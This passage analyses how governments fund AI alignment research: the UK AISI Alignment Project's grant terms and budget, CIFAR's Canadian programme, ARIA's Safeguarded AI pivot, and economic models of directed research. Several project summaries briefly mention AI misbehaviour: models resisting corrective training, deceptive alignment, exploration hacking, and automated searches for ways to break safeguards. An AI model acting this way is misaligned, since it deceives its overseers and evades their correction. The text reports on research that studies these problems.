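
The Alignment Project is a coalition that had 16 members by 2026, including AISI itself. The public bodies included the Canadian and Australian institutes and, in Britain, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation. Other members included philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, investors such as Sympatico Ventures, and four large technology companies or AI developers: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that Amazon Web Services would provide free cloud credits for experiments.

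Applicants filled in one set of forms, and AISI ran the process for all the funders. Each funder could score the full applications by its own criteria as well as the five common ones, and could attach its own conditions. Projects funded by AISI and its parent department used a standard agreement. UK AISI's *How to apply* said this agreement was "not subject to negotiation" but that other funders might issue different terms. An applicant in September therefore couldn't know exactly which terms would apply if they won.

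Universities and nonprofits typically received grants, but a start-up might instead receive venture capital, where an investor funds the work in return for a stake in the company. AISI told applicants that this investment would come from private funders and follow the usual venture capital model. Because investors need a product that someone will buy, they might fund a tool for monitoring AI agents but almost certainly wouldn't fund a better bound for prover-estimator debate, so a theorist working on that needed a grant.

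The main attraction for a backer is that AISI has already reviewed the proposals. OpenAI's money came through Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helped administer the grant, and went to proposals that had already been through that review. OpenAI said that its contribution created no new selection process and did not influence the existing one. Company money could still shape the agenda in subtler ways, but the timing supports OpenAI's account for this round, since the call, the criteria and the shortlist all came before its announcement.

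The arrangement left AISI with the reading, coaching and checking, though only some of the money was its own. It also let AISI add about £12 million for outside research after the project's launch without funding the whole increase from its own budget.

### Why AISI's own projects were shorter

On the day of the launch, UK AISI recommended in the first version of *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that all projects last four to six months, and said it might consider longer ones case by case. Two weeks later, it limited this recommendation to projects "funded directly by AISI" and recommended 6 to 24 months for the fund in general. AISI's website gave one year as the default.

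AISI didn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March. A department has to spend most of its budget in the year it receives it, whereas a foundation can usually promise money for two years. If a project had started at the end of November 2025, as planned, a four-month grant would have ended at almost exactly the end of the financial year.

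There are hints of this in AISI's answers to applicants. When one applicant asked about starting in March 2026, AISI said it would try to accommodate later dates where they were essential, for instance "to align with a future financial year". The Challenge Fund's listing on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, gives the contract's start date as 1 April 2026, the first day of the new financial year. But it gives the same day as the end date, so the date may just be a placeholder.

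The explanation doesn't fit perfectly either, because a six-month project starting in late November would have run into May, after the financial year ended. Once the awards slipped to February, even a four-month project would cross into the next financial year. Either AISI found a way to pay for projects that spanned two financial years, or the year-end limit was never as strict as the original advice suggests.

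Grants of four to six months are awkward for research. At AISI's webinar for applicants, several people asked how they could hire a postdoctoral researcher for such a short project, starting two weeks after the agreement. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into the schedule, and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just because the team needed to hire. The money could pay for a PhD student's work on the project but not for a full four-year PhD. In practice, short grants suit people who can move an existing team member onto a new problem. They are less suitable for a new professor without a team, who may have more time to spend on alignment.

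### What a team signed up to

The funding agreement was between the funder and the host organisation, so it would end if the applicant moved to another university. AISI's answer included no procedure for transferring the money. This hardly matters for a four-month grant, but over two years it is a real risk for junior academics, who move often.

The fund covered all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, equipment, travel and a share of overheads, but it normally paid monthly in arrears. The host spent its own money first, reported on its milestones, and then claimed the money back. If a year-long project costs £300,000, or £25,000 a month, and each payment arrives a month after the claim, the host will be out of pocket by up to £50,000. A large university can easily cover that, but a nonprofit with three employees may not be able to. AISI said it might make one payment in advance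 in exceptional circumstances.

The Alignment Project paid grants monthly, an improvement it inherited from UK AISI's Challenge Fund. The Challenge Fund's original terms were to pay only when a project was complete, so the host of a £200,000 grant would have had to finance the whole £200,000 until then. After potential applicants complained, AISI switched to monthly payments, explaining in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it wanted to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations.

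**Monitoring.** The Research Sponsor followed the project after the award, typically through a monthly call. The sponsor and the team agreed the exact schedule and the financial and other measures of progress while revising the proposal. There were no compulsory visits. This is light supervision for each team, but the calls take AISI a lot of time in total. If each call takes two hours including preparation, 60 projects take 120 hours a month, most of one researcher's working time. AISI also offered its teams advice between reports.

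Recipients owned any intellectual property they developed with the money, but gave the Alignment Project a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use it and to pass that licence on to others. (AISI called the licence "irrecoverable", presumably meaning irrevocable.) The government could therefore give a useful method to an AI developer without asking its inventor again. The licence makes no difference for most alignment theory, because anyone can use a published theorem, but it matters more for software, such as a monitoring system that a start-up hopes to sell.

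In its answers to applicants, AISI made no general promise that they could publish their results. It told them that restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, that investors might have commercial concerns, and that they should clear up any requirements with the funder before releasing results. AISI also asked every team, under its actionability criterion, to plan how it would share its findings. Academics would have done well to settle the publication terms before signing, since results they could not publish would do little for their careers and nothing for other alignment researchers.

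A team that couldn't complete its project had to say so as soon as possible. After a formal review, the funders could stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless the team had valid reasons. AISI also reviewed a final report at the end of every project to check whether the team had achieved "all agreed outcomes".

These terms are normal for public money, but they suit open-ended research badly if the team promises a particular result. Suppose the theorist promised to remove the exponential factor, and after a year had instead found strong reasons to think nobody can. That might be the more valuable result, but it isn't the agreed outcome. AISI accepted research papers, code, experiments and prototypes as deliverables, so a careful applicant would promise a paper on whether the factor can be removed. Because the sponsor helped define the objectives, someone on the government's side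 understood why that wording was reasonable.

### £15 million, £27 million and £30 million

Three different figures for the size of the fund are in circulation. They mostly describe different moments.

The coalition had just over £15 million at the launch in July 2025. In February 2026, AISI announced £12 million more, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, and other contributors supplied the remaining £6.4 million or so, but AISI did not list their shares. The founders of Resolution, some of whom had run the fund, later called it a £30 million project. They may have been rounding up from "over £27 million" or counting later contributions, but they didn't say which.

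It is harder to tell how much of the money has gone to researchers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, states that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round. An earlier UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), described the £27 million as "available" and said that a second round would open in the summer, so readers could reasonably have assumed that some of the money was for that round.

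Both statements can be true if AISI added a few projects after February and committed the rest of the money to them. The average award would then be about £450,000, well within the normal range of £50,000 to £1 million. Alternatively, whoever updated the website may have treated the size of the fund as the amount awarded. It is also unclear whether the total includes cloud credits or venture investments, which aren't grants. The safest reading is that the coalition assembled at least £27 million in support and that, by AISI's account, the first round used it.

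### The second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government both said that applications for a second round would open that summer. For a time, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this to visitors looking for problems to work on. AISI later replaced the announcement on the fund's website with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run further academic grant programmes. The notice refers readers to AISI's general grants page, but doesn't name or date a successor or explain what changed.

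Two explanations are plausible, and both could be true. The first round may have used the whole £27 million, in which case a second would have needed new contributions from a coalition that had only just made its first. AISI may also have lacked the staff, since its chief scientist and several of the people who ran the fund left for Resolution that year. A new round on the same model would have needed people to read hundreds of pitches, coach a hundred applicants and then follow dozens of projects, while the first 60 projects still needed monthly calls. A shortage of money across AISI is a less convincing explanation, at least by October, when the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute.

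The change was hardest on applicants who had nearly won funding. AISI had told all unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again in a later round. It gave them no individual feedback, but those on the shortlist had received a sponsor's comments. Among the funded teams, a project that began soon after the February announcement and lasts the default one year will end in early 2027. If it is going well, the team can request more money by submitting a rationale, a budget and an assessment of the likely impact, but AISI has said that additional funding "is not guaranteed".

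## Leaving the choice of projects to another body: CIFAR in Canada and ARIA in Britain

Running the Alignment Project took a lot of AISI's staff time. A government can avoid most of that work by giving another organisation a budget and letting it choose the projects. Canada did this with CIFAR. Britain has also done it, alongside AISI, with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded agency that dates from 2022.

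At CIFAR, academics choose among proposals that other academics submit. ARIA instead appoints a programme director with a theory about what someone should build, and the director finds outside teams to build it.

### Who runs the Canadian programme

Canada often pays for AI research through intermediaries. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* describes agreements with outside organisations, including CIFAR, as the main way the government carries out its AI strategy. So when the government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, it already had a partner in CIFAR to which it could give C$27 million. CIFAR said it would steer the research together with Toronto's Vector Institute, Montréal's Mila and Edmonton's Amii, the three institutes that Canada funds as national centres for AI.

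The programme has had two co-directors since December 2024: Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Catherine Régis, a health law specialist at the Université de Montréal and Mila. They lead a research council whose nine other members came from the national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia, as Lowey reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025).

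The National Research Council's place on this body is the clearest link between CIFAR's programme and government-directed research. The Council's own projects cover government priorities, such as cybersecurity, and work with other countries' institutes. A minister who wants an answer to a particular question can therefore ask the Council, and has less reason to press CIFAR for one.

The Canadian institute itself may employ no researchers. No public description from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives a number of research staff, though the extra C$50 million that the government promised in June 2026 could pay for some.

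### What the co-directors wanted to fund

At a webinar in February 2025, Papernot and Régis said they planned to start with the known and emerging risks of AI, such as deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to privacy, rather than the longer-term possibility that far more intelligent systems could threaten humanity's survival. They used the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads, to choose the first topics. To keep the programme focused, they ruled out research on AI's energy use. They also wanted the research to help Canadians adopt AI because, Régis said, people won't use AI they think is unsafe.

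This left only a little room for alignment. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson 2026) lists the loss of human control among the programme's concerns, along with discrimination, deepfakes, cyberattacks and unreliable information. Alignment proposals had to compete with proposals on all of these, whereas in the Alignment Project they competed only with each other.

### CIFAR's grants

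The basic grant, called a Catalyst, pays C$100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Groups working on longer-term problems can get up to C$700,000 over two or three years through a Solution Network. CIFAR also funds four Canadian teams in the Alignment Project. Each team gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

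CIFAR made its first awards fairly quickly. Catalyst proposals were due on 27 February 2025, and CIFAR announced ten winners on 4 June, 14 weeks later. The Alignment Project took 23 weeks from its first deadline to its announcement, although its applicants had to write a second, full proposal in that time. In November 2025, CIFAR added two Solution Networks, one on AI-generated evidence in the legal system and one on linguistic inequality. CIFAR's total for the year was C$2.4 million for 12 projects, exactly what ten Catalyst grants and two full-size networks would cost.

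The four Alignment Project teams followed in February 2026. Their first year costs C$660,000 in total, which leaves C$340,000 of the C$1 million that Canada promised the project. That could fund about two of the teams for a second year, if no other costs come out of it. In March, CIFAR gave just over C$1 million to eight more Catalyst projects, all "sociotechnical", meaning that they combine computer science with the social sciences or humanities.

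These awards add up to a little over C$4 million, or 15% of CIFAR's budget, about a third of the way through its agreement with the government. The true share is probably higher, because Davidson also lists a Mila project on companion chatbots and a Vector Institute study of 11 AI models in the programme's work for 2025, and neither is among the ten Catalyst projects or matches the subject of a network. Still, CIFAR was spending slowly for a programme that had to use C$27 million by March 2029.

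### How much of it is alignment research

The table sorts the 24 projects by their published descriptions. "Direct" projects try to make a general AI model or agent follow its intended goals or rules, or to detect when it doesn't. "Related" projects test, secure or supervise AI systems, or study how they learn, in ways that could help alignment researchers. The rest deal mainly with how people use AI or how it affects them.

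| Round | Direct | Related | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst projects, June 2025 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst projects, March 2026 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Another reader could reasonably put three or four of these in a different category. For example, Gauthier Gidel's automated search for ways to break a language model's safeguards is listed here as "related" because it mostly concerns attacks by people.

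The three direct projects from 2025 take quite different approaches:

- **Yoshua Bengio** wants to train AI to infer the hidden reasons behind a model's output and judge how accurate they are. This could lead to a monitor that stops AI agents from doing harm.
- **Gillian Hadfield** uses debate, but for a different purpose from AISI. AISI hopes debate will expose false answers, while Hadfield wants to test and improve how AI agents reason about social norms when people's values conflict.
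- **Sheila McIlraith** wants to turn descriptions of desired behaviour, such as a company's training manual, into formal rules for an AI agent that people can also read.

In the Alignment Project, Zhijing Jin is looking for game-theoretic guarantees about groups of AI agents, and Linglong Kong asks whether corrective training can reliably remove behaviour that a model resists losing. Bei Jiang studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 99% chance of missing it. Statisticians have methods for estimating such small probabilities, but people who test language models seldom use them. Yonatan Kahn's project, which is further from alignment, uses simulated particle physics to produce data with a known structure, so that researchers can check what a model has learned from it.

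*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight projects from March 2026. The one most directly about alignment is by Clemens Possnig and colleagues, who want to train models on which answers people prefer and how strongly they prefer them. One of their tools is quadratic voting, where casting several votes on one question uses up the square of that number in credits, so people save their votes for what they care about most. The other projects include one on Indigenous communities' control of AI and two on AI's influence on political views. Michael Inzlicht's project has "deceptive alignment" in its title, but it studies whether a chatbot's apparent empathy makes patients trust it too much. Alignment researchers normally use the phrase for a model that behaves well during training while hiding different goals.

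The seven direct projects received about C$920,000, a little under a quarter of the money in these four rounds. More than half of that C$920,000 went to the three projects in the Alignment Project, where AISI had called for alignment proposals and run the first selection. So the C$1 million that Canada put into a British-led fund paid for more direct alignment research than the first C$2.4 million of its own programme. CIFAR mostly funded what its directors said they would fund, so this isn't a failure on its part. But a government that wants alignment research in particular should write that into its agreement with an intermediary.

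CIFAR is independent of ministers, but not necessarily of the researchers it funds. All ten of the first Catalyst projects included someone from Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute, which also supplied much of the research council. These institutes employ many of Canada's best AI researchers, so a fair process could easily have produced that result. It may also have reflected who heard about the call first. The share later fell to three of the four Alignment Project teams and three of the eight sociotechnical teams.

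### How an ARIA programme director works

ARIA starts by appointing a programme director rather than by calling for proposals. The director typically serves for three years, with a possible two more, and first chooses an area of research. The director then publishes a thesis arguing that a capability is possible and worth paying for, divides the work into parts and looks for teams to do each one. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors set the teams' technical goals, redirect their efforts and cut projects that aren't working. The model comes from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

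David Dalrymple, a software engineer, used this arrangement to set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024. Dalrymple wanted to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. For example, if an electricity company wanted an AI system to control part of the grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI would produce a controller and a proof that, according to the model, the controller meets the specification. The company would use the controller only if a simple, trusted program confirmed the proof.

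This can work because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. To show that a grid will settle down after a disturbance, an engineer can look for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling until the grid is stable, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. Finding one by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but an AI can search for one and a much simpler program can check it. The proof is still only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers leave out a way for the grid to fail, the grid may still fail in that way even after the AI has proved the controller safe.

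The original plan had three parts:

- **Tooling** would produce the mathematical languages for writing models and specifications, and the software for checking proofs. ARIA wanted its theory teams, of which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18, to produce a single dissertation-length definition of these languages. For the software and user interfaces, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams, with a decision after 12 months on whether each should continue.
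- **Machine learning** would train AI systems to use the tools. ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for one nonprofit to do all of this work.
- **Applications** would try the method on real problems. In April 2025, nine teams started work on this part, two of them under researchers from Oxford, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported.

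If one of CIFAR's Catalyst projects fails, the others can carry on much as before. ARIA's theory teams, however, were all contributing to one definition, so it was the director's job to make their work fit together.

### How ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to choose the machine-learning organisation in two stages. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then opened the competition for the single grant to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

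Shortly before that deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody. AI companies' general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's account of what happened next. It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could abandon a competition so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and they called the chief executive, who agreed too. ARIA later moved the £18 million to tooling.

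Most public funders would be unlikely to do this, because an official who cancels a competition days before it closes has to explain the waste, but can blame the panel for the result if it goes ahead. Dalrymple's forecast also looks sound. By May 2026, Ammann could cite, in *Safeguarded AI*, an AI model that had rebuilt 16,000 lines of scientific software without help, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But some of the waste fell on the applicants. ARIA had funded some of them to write proposals, and others may have prepared theirs at their own expense.

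In the applications part, ARIA then cancelled the second round of grants for uses such as energy networks and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity instead. Dalrymple had hoped this part would show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a narrow, checked channel, which would be safer than giving everyone a general chatbot. This made most sense if companies kept their riskiest models from the public. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that events had disproved that hypothesis.

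ARIA let the existing application teams finish their projects and considered extending a few. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. A team like that can't easily switch to proving that an operating system is secure. Redirecting a programme may therefore mean replacing the people in it, even if the programme keeps its funding.

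Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. The projects use AI to help prove that important software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the short sprints let teams set more ambitious goals as AI improves. ARIA is accepting more proposals in quarterly batches but may fund none of them.

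These changes took the programme further from alignment. Under its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that checks its work. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. One of the eight projects is about containing AI agents, but most of the new work protects systems from attackers. Safeguarded AI now depends on alignment research at least as much as it contributes to it. Ammann lists whether alignment methods will succeed as an open question for the programme, because its tools will be less useful if the AI agents that use them are unreliable.

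### Distance from ministers

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised CIFAR's choices in its announcements, but nothing in them suggests that he made those choices. CIFAR had independent control of a programme of small projects, but the government could still pursue its own preferences by funding work directly, and it made its largest investment this way. In September 2026 it put C$150 million into LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to build a new kind of AI model. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, reports that Germany added €100 million. Canada's share is more than five times CIFAR's total budget for AI safety research, and 1,500 times Bengio's Catalyst grant of the year before.

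Everyone Dalrymple credits with the decision to cancel the £18 million grant worked for ARIA. A minister might have found it harder to withdraw the money so late, especially after announcing it. Politics can still affect ARIA. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about a conflict of interest with Clifford's new job at Anthropic. That dispute didn't involve the agency's choice of projects.

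### Changing direction

CIFAR can change direction each time it opens a call. Most of its grants last a year, so it commits little money to any one idea and could devote its next round entirely to alignment. Once a project starts, CIFAR mostly leaves it alone. That protects a researcher with an unpopular idea, but it also means nobody at CIFAR has the job of combining 24 projects into one result.

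ARIA expects a programme's director to change it while the teams are working. This is valuable when AI is improving faster than the plan assumed, as it was in 2025, but it also concentrates the risk in the judgment of a few people. If Dalrymple had been wrong about general models, ARIA would have given up almost a third of its programme without an independent panel having had the chance to object. CIFAR's council could also make a bad choice, but it would matter little with C$100,000 at stake.

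### What government staff learn

Papernot argued for the Canadian approach on the grounds that a larger community of experts gives regulators more people to ask. CIFAR also expects its project teams to share their results beyond academia, and plans to make most of the work public. But as with any grant, the researchers outside government gain the most experience.

The Canadian government seems to be looking abroad for some of that experience. In October 2026 it renewed its AI security partnership with Britain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the partnership as combining Canada's research strengths with Britain's expertise in testing. The two governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If these go ahead, Canadian officials could learn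 from AISI how to test a model, but they would still learn about most Canadian research second-hand.

ARIA's staff learn much more from the work they fund, because a director who sets a team's goals every few weeks has to understand what the team is doing. This is also why Ammann could take over from Dalrymple without a long introduction. But ARIA is separate from AISI, which advises ministers on advanced AI, and ARIA expects its directors to return to their own fields when their terms end. Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027. Unless AISI or another part of government hires the people who ran it, the government will lose much of what they learned.

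## Who decides what gets studied

ARIA's leaders could drop an £18 million competition after a short conversation because they had not yet signed a grant. A funder with 60 signed agreements has much less freedom. Its staff also know less about each project than the researchers, who know whether a method is going badly, whether a better question has turned up, and whether a project presented as new is really last year's. The funder may find out late or never, which economists call a delegation problem.

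A funder can steer outside research through its call for proposals, selection, milestones and renewal. A call takes little effort and reaches every applicant, but it may not rule much out. The Alignment Project's call, for example, asked for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or to design systems that wouldn't attempt them, and UK AISI also welcomed ideas that weren't on its list of problems. At selection the funder has full control, but nobody has learned anything from the research yet. Milestones help the funder notice when a team has stalled, but they also hold a good team to a plan it made when it knew least. The possibility of renewal gives a team a reason to care what the funder thinks, but only if the team expects more money to be available.

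The length of a grant also affects what people do with it. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. These are survey answers, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that a funder offering six-month grants will get quick, safe projects whatever kind it asks for.

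A government can redirect its own staff without waiting for a grant to come up for renewal. It gives up that power when it funds outside researchers through a grant, so it should get something in return.

### What freedom is worth to a researcher

Funding outside alignment research may be cheaper for a government AI institute than doing it in-house. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a mathematical model in which researchers accept lower pay if they can choose how to work. They compare universities with private firms, but the only difference that matters in the model is who controls the work.

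A project has to pass through several stages, and it is worth nothing unless all of them succeed. At each stage a researcher can take a practical approach, which may move the project forward, or an alternative that won't. The model uses these quantities:

- **k** is the number of stages.
- **V** is the value of the finished result.
- **p** is the chance that a stage succeeds if the researcher takes the practical approach.
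- **α** is the chance that the researcher will prefer the practical approach.
- **R** is the pay a researcher would accept for a job with complete freedom.
- **z** is the extra pay that would make up for having to take the less appealing approach.

Neither the employer nor the researcher knows which approach the researcher will prefer until the researcher has started thinking about the problem. A researcher who is free to choose will work for a wage of R. One who is directed must always take the practical approach, which will be unwelcome with probability 1 − α, and so asks for R + (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay that would make up for having to take an unwelcome approach.

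At the last stage, the expected gain from directed research is pV − R − (1 − α)z. The expected gain from free research is αpV − R, because a free researcher takes the practical approach only some of the time. The difference is (1 − α)(pV − z), so directed research is better exactly when pV is greater than z. α doesn't affect which option is better, because direction matters only when the researcher would have taken a different approach.

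The same rule applies at earlier stages, except that success is worth less there, since it only buys a chance at the next stage. Suppose a project has three stages and the finished result is worth £1 million. Each stage has a 50% chance of success, researchers prefer the practical approach 80% of the time, R is £50,000 and z is £100,000. A directed researcher then costs £70,000. Working backwards from the end gives:

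| Stage | Value of success at this stage | Expected gain if directed | Expected gain if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | £1,000,000 | £430,000 | £350,000 |
| Middle | £430,000 | £145,000 | £122,000 |
| First | £145,000 | £2,500 | £8,000 |

The funder does best to let the first researcher work without direction and to direct the other two. If the project had a fourth stage at the beginning, it wouldn't be worth starting under either arrangement.

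In this model, giving researchers freedom is both better than directing them and worth the cost only if αz is greater than R. This means that a free researcher who does useful work 80% of the time must cost less than 80% as much as a directed one. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by the economist Scott Stern of biologists with new PhDs and several job offers. The jobs that offered more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. At that discount, free researchers would have to choose the practical approach at least 70–80% of the time, which is a demanding requirement.

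Aghion and colleagues think Stern's figures understate the advantage of freedom. Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and some researchers wouldn't take a directed job at any realistic salary. The basic model also leaves out the cost of the managers who direct the research.

In a second version of the model, a researcher who pursues the alternative approach sometimes starts a new line of research. Directing researchers is then better only if pV exceeds z plus the expected value of the discoveries it would prevent. This version suits alignment better because researchers disagree about which approach is practical and which is a detour.

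### Applying the model to a government institute

A government institute doesn't fit neatly into the model, because it directs its staff and also tends to pay less than AI companies. It can do both only if its staff value something else about the job. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving lists some possible attractions: access to senior decision-makers, a chance to affect policy, and colleagues who take AI seriously. People who apply to an institute may also already want to do its work. If α is close to 1, direction costs almost nothing, because the institute rarely has to overrule anyone.

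This arrangement is fragile. If ministers change the institute's priorities, staff may end up doing work they wouldn't have chosen, without any extra pay. In the model, they would then leave. The 2026 departures from the Alignment Team are poor evidence for this, though they look like an example. Irving gave family reasons for leaving and called AISI "my favourite job to date".

Formal control also differs from control in practice. Aghion and colleagues consider an employer who must spend effort to learn which approach is practical and who, without that knowledge, has to let researchers do as they like. In the three-stage example, being able to overrule the researcher is worth £100,000 at the last stage (20% of £500,000) but only £14,500 at the first. Employers therefore interfere less at the start, though they can't credibly promise to stay out. A minister has the formal power to redirect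 AISI's work on debate but probably can't judge whether a new definition of stability is any good, whereas a research director can. If an institute loses people with that judgment, it can still change its researchers' questions but will do so badly.

The case for having the state direct alignment research depends on how well the director can choose an approach. If V is the value of avoiding a catastrophe, pV will exceed z at almost any stage, so someone might use the same formula to argue that alignment is too important to leave to researchers' tastes and that the state should hire everyone and tell them what to do. But if the director picks the right approach with probability q, and q is lower than α, directed research costs more and succeeds less often, however large V is.

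Resolution's founders, who include two of the most experienced people to have led AISI's alignment work, write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own. This is a reason to doubt that q is much higher than α for alignment theory. But q is probably much higher than α for testing a new model before release, because the institute knows which tests it needs and by what date.

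A grant programme also has an advantage that the model leaves out. The model assumes that nobody knows a researcher's preferences at the time of hiring, but grant applicants describe what they want to do. A funder with 800 applications can pick people who already want to work on its problems and pay them an academic salary. At least at first, it gets most of the benefit of directing research without the cost. But it can choose only from those who apply, and applicants may describe their existing research in whatever terms seem likely to win funding. How well this works depends on how much researchers will change what they study for the money.

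### The price of a change of subject

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much funding it takes to get American biomedical scientists to change what they study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, runs open competitions in which scientists can propose almost anything. It also publishes requests for applications on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2–3 million for each.

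Myers used software to compare the text of each request with scientists' earlier papers, scoring two documents as similar if they shared many topics, especially rare ones. Myers then looked at who applied, across 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of answering a given request. Scientists were more likely to apply when the subject was closer to their earlier work or the pot of money was bigger, so Myers could work out how much extra money made up for a more distant subject. The calculation had to allow for competition, because a bigger pot attracts more rivals, which makes scientists look less interested in money than they are.

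Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation in similarity took a fourfold increase in funding. The abstract of an early version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year and described the scientist's move as "qualitatively small".

Myers's online appendix shows how small a difference of one standard deviation is, using the example of a team that had just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys. A typical next project for such a team would be a vaccine for the monkey equivalent of HIV, again tested in monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to its Zika work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. Myers estimates that the team would need four times the funding to be as happy working on the HIV-like virus as on dengue. The appendix also gives an economics example, in which the same distance separates two papers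 on drug research, one about the advantages of size and the other about experience and alliances. That example only illustrates the distance, since Myers didn't estimate how much more funding economists would need.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, calculated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a larger change of 30% in research direction. That is about £3 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, three times the Alignment Project's normal maximum. If complexity theorists were as costly to redirect as biomedical scientists, AISI could not have afforded to change what they study very much.

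There are good reasons to think theorists are cheaper to move to a new subject. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment, and single items often cost over $100,000. A mathematician mainly has to learn new definitions. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted requests to fill gaps that scientists had neglected, so those subjects may have been unusually unattractive. But mathematicians, like biomedical scientists, have spent years becoming experts in their current subject, which makes them harder to move.

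The 800 applications to the Alignment Project don't show whether it drew researchers into new work. The first form was short, so applying took little effort, and AISI hasn't shown how much the proposals differed from the applicants' previous work. A call for proposals mostly attracts researchers whose work is already close to its topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to an NIH request had about 100 times the effect on whether a researcher applied as being at the 80th percentile.

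Myers's findings therefore support the Alignment Team's plan to restate gaps in a safety case as problems in existing fields. If it is expensive to get a complexity theorist to move to AI safety, it makes sense to restate the question as one in complexity theory. A theorist who shrinks Bob's computation has hardly changed subject. The same findings are discouraging where the team couldn't restate a gap, as with exploration hacking. A researcher would have to leave a familiar problem and spend months working out what the new one is, and a one-year grant may not be enough to persuade them.

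One response is to reserve money for each gap, as the NIH does. Thomas Insel, a former director of its mental health institute, said targeted requests were meant to support risky work that might do badly in ordinary peer review, open up neglected fields, and build integrated programmes that unsolicited grants might not create. The Alignment Project's single broad call let good proposals on popular problems crowd out the rest. Reserving money would prevent that, but it might attract very few qualified applicants, and the funder would have to be willing to leave the money unspent.

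### What happens after the move

Scientists who won targeted grants changed what they worked on. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had requested.

Myers has given conflicting accounts of how long the changes of direction lasted. In 2019 Myers wrote that the effects faded after four to five years. In lecture slides in *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) answers the question of whether the changes persist with just "yes". The figures in the online appendix stop five years after the award, so both accounts leave the longer term open. The grants still changed behaviour for several years, which may be long enough for a government that expects the important decisions about AI to come soon.

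Targeted grants produced at least as many publications as open grants. Myers found that more productive scientists may have been applying for the targeted grants, which could more than offset their extra cost.

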